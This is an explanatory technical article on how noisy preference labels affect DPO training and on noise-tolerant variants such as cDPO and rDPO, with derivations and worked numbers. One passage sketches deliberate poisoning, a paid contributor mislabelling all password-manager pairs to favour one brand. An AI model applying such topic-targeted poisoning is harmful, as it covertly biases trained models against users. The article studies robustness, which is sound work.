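# Loss functions for learning from noisy preference labels, and the limits of their noise tolerance

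## Preference labels, the DPO loss and the kinds of noise

Language models are first pretrained to continue text of every sort, good and bad. Developers usually finish training with a much smaller stage of preference learning. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better, and training then makes responses of the better sort more likely. Some of those records are wrong, and others concern matters on which competent people differ. The loss function, which turns each record into a penalty for training to reduce, determines how much harm a bad record can do. Researchers have proposed many loss functions to limit that harm. A large share of them modify the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler route to the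 same goal as reinforcement learning.

### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a label saying which response is better. Write y_w for the response labelled better and y_l for the one labelled worse. The usual account of where labels come from is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden quality score, or reward, r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first response at

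p* = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability. Under this model, even honest labels can be inconsistent. When the true preference probability p* is 0.88, an average of 12 in 100 honest labels go to the response with the lower reward.

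Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the labels, then trained the language model to produce responses that scored well, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting model, the reference model. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that this penalised problem has an exact solution. The best model π takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales:

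π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, however, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the margin:

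m = β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).

Each half of this expression is the implicit reward of one response, meaning how far training has raised or lowered its probability relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the recorded label:

ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO still penalizes drift implicitly, through the reference model.

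The loss depends on a pair only through the margin m. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the response labelled better while halving that of the other. Then m = 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.69. The margin is positive when the model favours the response labelled better more strongly than the reference model does, and negative when it favours that response less strongly. The sign does not determine which response the model is now more likely to write, because the reference model may have strongly favoured one of them.

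### Why contradicted labels push hardest

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ against the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule that gradient is ℓ′(m) times the gradient of m, and

ℓ′(m) = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) = −σ(−m).

The gradient for one pair is therefore

∇ℓ = −β · σ(−m) · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)).

The last bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the response labelled better and lowers that of the other. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight, which scales the pair's contribution to the update. The weight is 0.12 at m = 2, where the model's ranking matches the label, 0.50 at m = 0, and 0.98 at m = −4, where the model's ranking is the reverse of the label.

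At the first step of training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and correct and flipped labels have equal weight. The asymmetry grows as the model learns. Suppose the model has learned from many similar pairs to favour the better response in a given pair by a margin of 4. A correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.02, so it barely changes the model. A flipped label turns the margin into −4 and has a weight of 0.98, about 55 times as much, in the wrong direction. If the direction terms are of similar size, one such flipped pair outweighs eight correctly labelled pairs at m = 2.

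Rafailov and colleagues regarded the weighting as a strength. In their experiments, a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate, and if the labels are right, the pairs that the model gets wrong are exactly the ones it should learn from. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, called the same weighting risky because a large disagreement may mean that the label is wrong. Each view seems correct to the extent that its assumption about the labels holds. The margin measures how much the model and the label disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The damage from a wrong label is limited, because the weight never exceeds 1 and correct labels on similar pairs pull the model back, but it does not decrease as the label becomes more implausible.

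### Four things called noise

Researchers use "noise" for at least four things. The simplest is an annotator's mistake. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, give an example from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other recommendations. In one response, the assistant says it is an expert on board games. In the other, it suggests dancing, visiting the beach, hiking or cooking together. The original annotator chose the first response, a label that almost anyone would correct on a second look.

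A second look does not help when annotators share a bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 model answers containing a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added no new information. When asked which version was better, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded one in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. Those judges are now old, but people have biases of this kind too. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that an assertive tone skews how many factual errors annotators perceive. A model can also learn a consistent bias. Once it has, the biased pairs have large positive margins and low weights, and the loss gives no sign that their labels may be wrong.

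In a contested pair, neither label is wrong, because each reflects somebody's preference. In another of Yeh and colleagues' examples, a user wants more places to visit in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping and craft beer. Competent annotators will split according to taste, so p* is near one half.

In deliberate poisoning, unlike the other kinds of noise, someone chooses which pairs to mislabel. Suppose a prompt asks which password manager to use, and one response compares several products fairly while the other praises a single brand. A contributor paid by that brand labels the second response better, and does the same on every prompt about passwords, but labels everything else carefully. The overall share of false labels stays very small, but nearly all the labels on that topic may be false.

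Papers do not always separate these kinds of noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) counts both incorrect and ambiguous pairs as noisy. *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotator error from legitimate pluralism, then argues that the two are equivalent for an algorithm that seeks a single, unified preference. Whether a training method should seek one is a separate dispute.

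### Uniform and pair-dependent flips

Theory needs a sharper definition, and most of it uses the flip rate η: the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the uncorrupted one. Under uniform noise, η is the same for every pair, whatever the prompt, the responses or the annotator. Analyses assume that η is below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. The recorded label then favours the first response with probability

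(1 − η)p* + η(1 − p*).

With p* = 0.9 and η = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. In ordinary classification, theorists also worry about flip rates that differ between classes, but Liang and colleagues point out that preference data don't have this problem, because swapping the order of the two responses swaps the label.

Under pair-dependent noise, η varies from pair to pair. For instance, tired annotators may slip more often on long responses. Cao and colleagues model one form of this noise by giving each annotator a separate reliability, so a pair's flip rate depends on who labelled it. Shared bias and poisoning are pair-dependent almost by definition. Uniform noise is a reasonable first description of slips, but of few other kinds of noise.

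Contested pairs fit neither description, because their disagreement comes from p* rather than η. If p* is one half, the formula gives one half at every flip rate, so flipping labels changes nothing on average. Labels alone also cannot separate p* from η. The figure of 0.74 could come from a pair with p* = 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, or from a pair with p* = 0.74 and no flips. Even a thousand annotators per pair could not distinguish the two cases without other information about the annotators or the responses.

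### How common noisy labels are

Papers on robust losses, including those by Liang and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, often cite a noise rate of 20–40%. Cao and colleagues cite two sources for it. The first, a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, is about binary classification and is older than the datasets in question. The second, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), has a table of rates from earlier work. Most of the table's rows concern labels from reward models or AI judges. The only row on human labels lists a rate of 19–37%, attributed to Zheng and colleagues.

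Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's view, and describe the 19–37% as noise in crowd workers' labels. The figures come from a study by Zheng and colleagues, who recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students whom they considered experts, to compare chatbot answers to 80 questions. Two labellers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time when ties also counted as votes. The 19% and 37% are therefore how often two labellers disagreed, under two ways of scoring the same set of judgements, rather than how often labels differed from a ground truth.

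Even if all of those differences came from error, the error rate would be lower than the disagreement rate. Suppose each pair has one right answer and each labeller independently misses it with probability e. Two labellers then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 19% implies that e is about 11%. This calculation does not apply to the 37%, which includes ties. The table's figure of 15–34% for AI feedback on the same questions matches the rate at which GPT-4 and the human labellers differed, and the human was not always the better judge in those cases. When Zheng and colleagues showed labellers a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

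Relabelling comes closer to measuring error. Yeh and colleagues had three experienced members of their laboratory rejudge 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH and took the majority verdict. The majority preferred the response marked as rejected in 25% of the pairs, and judged both responses bad in another 25%. The sample is small (sampling error alone is about seven points either way on the 25%), and the relabellers applied their own sense of "better". Among pairs on which the three disagreed with one another, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the disagreements to mislabelling, compared with 37% to differing thresholds, 29% to differing criteria and 28% to subjective questions. That breakdown leaves out the pairs on which all three disagreed with the dataset's label, which probably contain most of the labelling slips.

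Annotators also disagree in larger datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, it found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These percentages are not comparable with the 19% above, because four people have more chances to disagree than two. In hand-coded samples of the disagreements, a difference over length contributed to 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

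Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. *Diverging Preferences* reports a chance-corrected agreement score, κ, of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 88.9% agreement and a κ of 0.76 between human raters who had only to say whether a response violated a stated rule. Those two figures come from 90 comparisons, and the κ statistics are not all of the same type, but the gap is wide. The format of the judgement also matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that 60% of its feedback data could yield contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators rated responses singly or ranked them. This evidence supports 20–40% as a rough figure for how often judgements of a pair differ, but there is little support for using it as an estimate of how often a label is wrong. The true rate of slips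 in the large datasets remains unknown.

### An early measurement of the harm

The same paper by Gao, Alon and Metzler is the source of a second popular claim, that ten points more noise can lower the win rate by thirty points. They needed labels that were certain to be correct, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model (T5-Large, with 770 million parameters) produced pairs of responses for two tasks, helpful dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. The reward model labelled the pairs. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and used DPO to train the small model on the result. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

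They corrupted labels in three ways. The first flipped every label with the same probability. The second drew each label at random with a probability that depended on the difference in reward, so close pairs flipped most often. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature, and DPO already assumes this kind of randomness. The third added independent random errors to the reward scores before comparing them.

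Below a noise rate of 30%, ten further points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Drops of 20 to 30 points appeared only above 40% noise, a condition that Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both omit when they repeat the thirty-point figure. Training still gave a win rate above one half at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model worse than its starting point. Counting labels roughly explains the shape of this curve. If labels are flipped uniformly at rate η, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by 1 − 2η of the total, which is 0.6 at a flip rate of 20%, 0.4 at 30%, 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. Each ten-point increase in noise reduces this margin by 0.2, so the increase from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Although a single flipped label can have a very strong effect, correct labels on similar pairs therefore appear to prevent most of the damage at moderate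 noise rates.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise at equal rates and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. Their results don't support extending this conclusion to shared bias or poisoning, because none of their three procedures favours a particular kind of content, so the errors had no consistent direction for the model to learn. The study also used only one model, which is small by today's standards, and the arbiter that defined the correct labels also scored the results.

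Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies while keeping the standard DPO loss. Stronger regularisation, through a larger β or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), generally did not help and sometimes hurt. Discarding pairs with a small difference in reward helped against the two types of noise that concentrate on close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against uniform flips, which affect clear and close pairs alike. The filter used the same reward model that had defined the true preferences, and practitioners have no access to such a model.

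## What it means for a loss to tolerate noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler kept the DPO loss and changed the training around it. Most later work changes the loss and describes the new one as "robust" or "noise-tolerant". These terms refer to at least four properties, and a loss can have one without another. DPO counts as robust under some published definitions but not others.

### Four demands on a loss

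By one definition, a loss is fully noise-tolerant if training on unlimited clean labels and training on unlimited labels flipped at a uniform rate η give the same best solution for every η below one half. Liang and colleagues check this by comparing the preference probabilities of the two best models. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues make the stricter demand that whenever one reward function has a lower average loss than another on clean labels, it also has the lower average loss on noisy ones. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the user knows the flip rate, and they require a loss whose average over the flips equals the DPO loss on the uncorrupted label. Keeping the optimum unchanged has little value alone, because a loss of zero at every margin does so too but teaches a model nothing, as van Rooyen,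 Menon and Williamson point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015).

A second requirement is that the margin order the responses correctly, favouring the first whenever p* is above one half. Van Rooyen and colleagues use a similar definition for ordinary classification. They call a method robust if clean and noisy training lead to classifiers with the same error rate on clean data, and that error rate depends only on the sign of each score. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward function ranks all responses as the true reward does, the model that best balances this reward against drift from the reference model earns a higher true reward, on average, than the reference model. The proof assumes that the responses are not all equally good and that the reference model gives each of them a nonzero probability. It does not establish how large the improvement is.

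Some uses also need correct preference probabilities, meaning that σ(m) equals p*. A pair with p* = 0.55 should have a margin of 0.20, and a pair with p* = 0.95 a margin of 2.94. A loss that preserves only the order might give both pairs the same large margin, and the model would then assign a probability close to 1 to a near tie.

The remaining requirement is limited influence, which concerns the effect of a single label rather than the optimum. DPO meets a weak version because its gradient weight never exceeds 1. A redescending loss meets a strong version because a label's influence fades to zero as the model disagrees with it more. The strong version is not necessary for noise to leave the optimum unchanged. For example, the linear loss 1 − m gives every label the same weight at every margin, yet it is fully noise-tolerant when something else keeps the margins finite.

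### What flips do to DPO's optimum

Take one pair and suppose that it receives unlimited labels. The formula given earlier for the probability that a recorded label favours the first response rearranges to

q = p* + (1 − 2p*)η.

Let m be the margin in favour of the first response, and write s = σ(m) for the model's preference probability. The average DPO loss on the pair is

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s).

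Its derivative with respect to s is −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), which is negative below s = q, zero at q, and positive above it. The best model therefore reproduces the noisy probability q exactly, with a margin of log(q/(1 − q)). Liang and colleagues prove this and conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant.

With p* = 0.8, for example, q is 0.68 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 0.56 at a flip rate of 0.4. The margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75 and then to 0.24. DPO therefore fails to keep its optimum or the right probabilities. It does keep the order, because

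q − 1/2 = (1 − 2η)(p* − 1/2),

and the factor 1 − 2η is positive at every flip rate below one half. By the definition that van Rooyen and colleagues use, DPO with a sufficiently flexible model is robust. They prove that this holds for any loss whose optimum on clean labels has the right sign.

The smaller margin still matters in practice. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model writes each half the time, and β is 0.5. With p* = 0.8, the best DPO model writes the better response 94% of the time after training on clean labels, 82% with a flip rate of 0.2, and 62% with a flip rate of 0.4. The model still favors the better response in all three cases, but at the highest flip rate most of the benefit of training is lost.

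Flips also shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a pair with p* = 0.8 keeps 54% of its margin, while a pair with p* = 0.99 keeps only 29%, falling from 4.60 to 1.35. Even if every honest annotator agrees on a pair, its optimal margin cannot exceed log((1 − η)/η), which is 1.39 at this flip rate. A user therefore cannot recover the original margins by multiplying them all by the same number. The preference probability moves by 2η|p* − 1/2|, so it changes least for contested pairs.

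### Why no loss can pass one half

The restriction to flip rates below one half comes from the data, not from DPO. Replacing p* with 1 − p* and η with 1 − η in the formula for q leaves q unchanged. For example, if honest annotators prefer the first response 80% of the time and 20% of labels flip, the labels favor the first response 68% of the time. The same is true if honest annotators prefer it only 20% of the time and 80% of labels flip. If the same swap applies to every pair, the two cases produce statistically identical datasets, whatever their size.

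A training method that sees only the data must produce the same model in both worlds, apart from its own randomness. Since the right order in one world is the wrong order in the other, no loss can be right in both. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, usually the assumption that annotators are right more often than not, which appears in theorems as "η < 1/2". If the noise is uniform, recovering the uncorrupted labels for a few dozen pairs can replace this assumption, because the recorded labels will match about 80% of them in one world and 20% in the other.

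The assumption is reasonable for most datasets as a whole, but it can fail on part of a dataset. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their method with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. This annotator flips the label on every pair where GPT-3.5 did better. The paper's theorems assume error rates below one half in each direction, so they do not cover this example.

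### The price of noise below one half

Below the ceiling, more data can compensate for noise, but the amount needed grows quickly with the noise rate. Score a label +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. The average score is (1 − 2η)(2p* − 1), so flips multiply the signal, 2p* − 1, by 1 − 2η. The standard error of an average of n scores is at most 1/√n, so n must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)² to keep the signal equally clear.

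| Flip rate η | q when p* = 0.8 | Optimal DPO margin | Data factor 1/(1 − 2η)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 100 |

UltraFeedback Binarized, one of the datasets that Liang and colleagues used, has about 64,000 prompts with one pair each. By this measure, flipping its labels at a rate of 0.2 would leave as much information as about 23,000 pairs with unflipped labels, and a rate of 0.4 would leave as much as about 2,600.

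For clear pairs the factor is an underestimate, because clean labels on a clear pair vary little. With p* = 0.8, it takes about 7 clean labels to bring the average score two standard errors above zero, about 27 labels at a flip rate of 0.2, and about 274 at a rate of 0.4. At 0.4, that is 38 times the clean figure, while the factor is only 25.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor by a different method, for a version of the DPO loss corrected for a known flip rate. It needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many samples as DPO needs on clean data. Their analysis assumes that the model's log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to normalisation, and that the starting model's responses cover those features well. It shows that this much data is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. The scoring argument suggests that no loss could need much less, at least near the ceiling,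 because the flips have removed the information from the labels before training.

### How a restricted model can get the order wrong

So far, training could set each pair's margin freely, without affecting other pairs. In a real model, the same parameters determine the margins of many pairs. Under that restriction, even a low flip rate can reverse the order, however much data there is.

The classic proof concerns boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, consider smooth, convex losses that never increase with the margin, have a negative slope at zero margin, and approach zero as the margin grows. The logistic loss in DPO meets all these conditions. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they construct four points that a straight line through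 the origin can classify perfectly, but the classifier that minimises the average loss on noisy labels gets two of them wrong.

In the construction, each point has two coordinates, the classifier's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct label of every point is positive. One point is at (1, 0). The other three are near the origin, with a "puller" at (γ, 5γ) and two "penalizers" at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The weights (1, 0) give all four points a positive score.

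With the logistic loss, a flip rate of 0.2 and γ = 0.05, a model that could set each margin freely would give every point a margin of 1.39. If w₂ = 0, the near points would reach that margin only if w₁ were about 28. The far point would then also have a margin of 28, and every flipped label on it would incur a loss of about 28. Training therefore keeps w₁ small and reduces the loss on the near points through w₂. Raising w₂ increases the puller's margin by five times as much as it decreases each penalizer's. Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives weights of about (1.64, 2.60). The far point then has a margin of 1.64 and the puller 0.73, but the penalizers have margins of −0.05 and are misclassified. Because the loss is convex, this is the global minimum, so further training cannot correct the error. Without flips, logistic training classifies all four points correctly.

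The logistic loss fails on this dataset only when the geometry is fairly extreme. At a flip rate of 0.2, γ must be below about 0.07, which puts the far point about fourteen times further out along the first axis than the others. The dataset is also tailored to the loss and the flip rate. However, the problem also occurs in larger datasets. Long and Servedio generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with the same three roles. A simple majority vote over 21 binary features could classify each dataset perfectly before they flipped 10% of the labels. A boosting method based on the logistic loss had an average training error of 30%, and two related methods with other convex losses averaged 33% and 27%.

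Neither early stopping nor a cap on the total size of the weights rules out the failure. Long and Servedio show that one can rotate the four points so that boosting reaches the bad solution in its first step, so early stopping does not help. They also give a second dataset for classifiers with the cap. For small enough γ, the cap keeps every margin close to zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line, so training puts all the weight on one feature and misclassifies the example that depends on the other. The same calculation gives the same wrong answer when no labels are flipped, so this dataset proves less about noise than it appears to.

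### The model, the loss or the regularisation

Long and Servedio said that the restriction to linear classifiers was essential, because an unrestricted model could give every error the same loss by classifying everything with the same low confidence. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, go further and attribute the failure to the linear model class alone, not to the losses or the algorithms.

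The reply from van Rooyen and colleagues shows that changing the loss can also make a linear model tolerate noise. They use the straight-line loss 1 − m, which is convex but falls without limit as the margin grows, so it does not meet Long and Servedio's conditions. The large gain from a correctly labelled point with a big margin offsets the large penalty from a flipped one. Its values at m and −m add up to a constant, so noise does not change the optimum in any model class. In a test on data of Long and Servedio's design, with 800 training examples and 125 repetitions, the straight-line loss made no errors up to a flip rate of 40%. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), had an average error of 15% at a flip rate of 10% and 42% at a flip rate of 40%.

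Van Rooyen and colleagues found a third remedy, which keeps the loss unchanged but penalizes the squared size of the weights strongly enough to keep all margins near zero. Any smooth convex loss of Long and Servedio's kind is almost straight there, so the classifier approaches the one that the straight-line loss would produce. Label flips multiply that classifier's weight vector by 1 − 2η, which shortens it but does not change its direction. On the four-point dataset with γ = 0.05, the vector points in the direction (1.15, 0.15), which classifies every point correctly. The method guarantees only that noise does not change the vector's direction, so a classifier this heavily constrained can still be poor on clean data.

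### What carries over to language models

Long and Servedio's example assumes a classifier with no constant term, which looks artificial for ordinary classification. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that adding a constant makes the example trivial, since the constant can label every point positive. In preference learning the assumption holds automatically, because the margin is a difference between two rewards and any constant added to both cancels. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, each preference pair becomes a point whose coordinates are the differences in those features, and the example applies unchanged.

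Suppose the two features are accuracy and level of detail, and honest annotators always prefer the more accurate response. In one pair, the better response is far more accurate and equally detailed. In another, it is slightly more accurate and much more detailed. In two more, it is slightly more accurate and slightly less detailed. If random slips flip a fifth of the labels, and the differences have the proportions above, a linear reward trained with the logistic loss will overvalue detail and prefer the less accurate response in the last two pairs. This happens even though the slips are not biased towards detail, because a flipped label adds a large loss when the margin is large.

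A language model has billions of parameters and is far more flexible than this, but whatever its capacity, the margins of overlapping pairs must add up. If A, B and C are responses to one prompt, the margin of A over C always equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. Flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, so the shrunken margins no longer add up.

In a hypothetical example, four responses have true rewards A = 6, B = 4, D = 2 and C = 0. Annotators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, and 20% of the labels flip. With unlimited data, DPO gives A a margin of 1.38 over C. It gives B over D and D over C margins of 0.99 each, which puts B 1.97 above C. The trained model therefore ranks B above A, although A would win 88% of direct comparisons with clean labels. Raising A's true reward would not help, because its margin over C cannot exceed 1.39 at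 this flip rate. With clean labels, the same three comparisons give the right order.

This failure depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they compare every pair among the four responses equally often, the order survives, because each response's optimal reward then rises with its average win rate, and uniform flips do not change the ranking of those averages. Datasets with a single pair of responses per prompt have no such overlapping pairs, but most of their pairs receive only one label, so the model has to learn from similar pairs with other prompts. In practice, this means that even a large model cannot set each margin freely. Long and Servedio's result shows that the order can go wrong under such sharing, but not how often it does in a large network.

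The remedy of keeping margins small has a partial counterpart in DPO. At the first step of training, all labels have equal weight, so flipping a label only reverses its gradient. The average update is therefore 1 − 2η times the clean one, in the same direction. Noise distorts that direction only as the margins grow. Raising β does not keep the margins small, because the optimal margin is log(q/(1 − q)) for every β. A larger β only lets the model reach that margin with smaller changes to its probabilities. This may partly explain why stronger regularisation through β generally failed to help in the experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler.

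## Label smoothing and correction for a known flip rate

Uniform flips move DPO's optimum from p* to q by a fixed formula, so a user who knows the flip rate can include that rate in the loss. Two popular losses do this by combining the DPO loss on the recorded label with the DPO loss on the opposite label. Each has one setting, the assumed flip rate ε. But they move the margin in opposite directions, and only one undoes the effect of the flips.

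### Deriving the two losses

If labels flip at rate ε, a recorded label is either an honest report or the reverse of one. The model's probability for it is therefore (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the negative logarithm of this sum is the exact loss under the noise model. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, which gives a simpler upper bound on that loss:

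ℓ_c(m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

Eric Mitchell proposed this loss in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO (cDPO). Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the noise model in this way. It is a form of label smoothing, a classification technique that treats a label as probably rather than certainly right. The training library TRL offers cDPO through its `label_smoothing` setting, according to a reply to athirdpath in the forum thread *Question about cDPO*.

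The second loss starts from the requirement that its average over the flips equal the DPO loss on the uncorrupted label. If the uncorrupted label has margin m, the recorded label has margin m with probability 1 − η and −m with probability η. The corrected loss L must therefore satisfy

(1 − η)L(m) + ηL(−m) = ℓ(m),

(1 − η)L(−m) + ηL(m) = ℓ(−m),

where the second line is the same requirement for the opposite label. Multiply the first line by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtract. The terms in L(−m) cancel, and L(m) is left with the factor (1 − η)² − η², which equals 1 − 2η. Hence

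L(m) = [(1 − η)ℓ(m) − ηℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2η).

Substituting this back into the first line confirms that the loss is unbiased. The user puts ε in place of η, so the proof holds only when ε = η.

This construction comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which deals with binary classification. Their version allows a different flip rate for each class, which preference data do not need. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the construction to DPO and called the result robust DPO (rDPO). They also describe versions for reward models and other preference losses. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) applies the correction to a DPO variant that uses finer-grained labels.

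The rDPO loss is unbiased at every setting of the model's parameters, no matter how flexible the model is. With unlimited data and the right ε, its average equals that of the DPO loss on clean labels, so rDPO avoids the failure that Long and Servedio constructed for linear models.

The two formulas look alike, and papers sometimes confuse them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives cDPO's formula, with a plus sign and no denominator, under the name rDPO. Readers comparing published results can check the sign to see which formula a paper gives.

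### Opposite changes to the margin

The difference is easiest to see after one simplification. Because log(1 + e^m) = m + log(1 + e^(−m)), the loss on the opposite label is ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Substituting this into both formulas gives

cDPO: ℓ(m) + εm,

rDPO: ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

Each loss is the DPO loss plus a term linear in the margin. This term penalizes large margins in cDPO and rewards them in rDPO. rDPO is therefore cDPO with a negative smoothing rate, −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −1/3 when ε is 0.2. Adding a linear term preserves convexity, so both losses stay convex in the margin. Natarajan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and note that the hinge loss can lose its convexity under the same correction.

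Differentiating gives a gradient weight of σ(−m) − ε for cDPO and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. With ε = 0.2, the weights are:

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (model agrees with the label) | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| −4 (model contradicts the label) | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

In the last row, rDPO gives a flipped label more weight than DPO does, which Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. rDPO still resists noise because it adds the same amount to the weight of every label, and correct labels are in the majority. Suppose annotators always prefer the response that the model favours by a margin of 4, and 20% of their labels flip. The average push towards that response under rDPO is 0.8 × 0.351 − 0.2 × 1.315 ≈ 0.018, exactly what DPO would give with clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO gives −0.18 and cDPO gives −0.30, so both shrink the margin.

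The correction therefore relies on averaging over many examples. The paper's variance formula implies that, for a margin m and a given uncorrupted label, the rDPO loss has a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). At a margin of 4, the standard deviation is 2.7 for a flip rate of 0.2 and 9.8 for a flip rate of 0.4, while the clean loss it estimates is only 0.02.

### The optimum when ε is right and when it is wrong

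Return to the pair with p* = 0.8 and η = 0.2, for which DPO's best model reproduces q = 0.68. For cDPO, smoothing replaces q with

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q),

which is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608 at ε = 0.2. For rDPO the optimum is

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is 0.48/0.6 = 0.80, the true probability. cDPO has the same effect on average as flipping a further 20% of the labels, for a total flip rate of 0.32. In the earlier example with two possible responses and β = 0.5, the best model writes the better response 94% of the time under rDPO, 82% under DPO and 71% under cDPO.

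These figures assume that ε is correct. Keeping η at 0.2 and varying ε gives:

| Assumed flip rate ε | cDPO: optimal σ(m) | cDPO: margin | rDPO: optimal σ(m) | rDPO: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.59 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.608 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.572 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.35 | 0.554 | 0.22 | none | none |

At ε = 0.35, the rDPO formula gives 1.1, which is too large to be a probability. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. In general, rDPO has a finite optimum on a pair only if ε is smaller than the share of recorded labels that favor the less often chosen response, which is 0.32 here.

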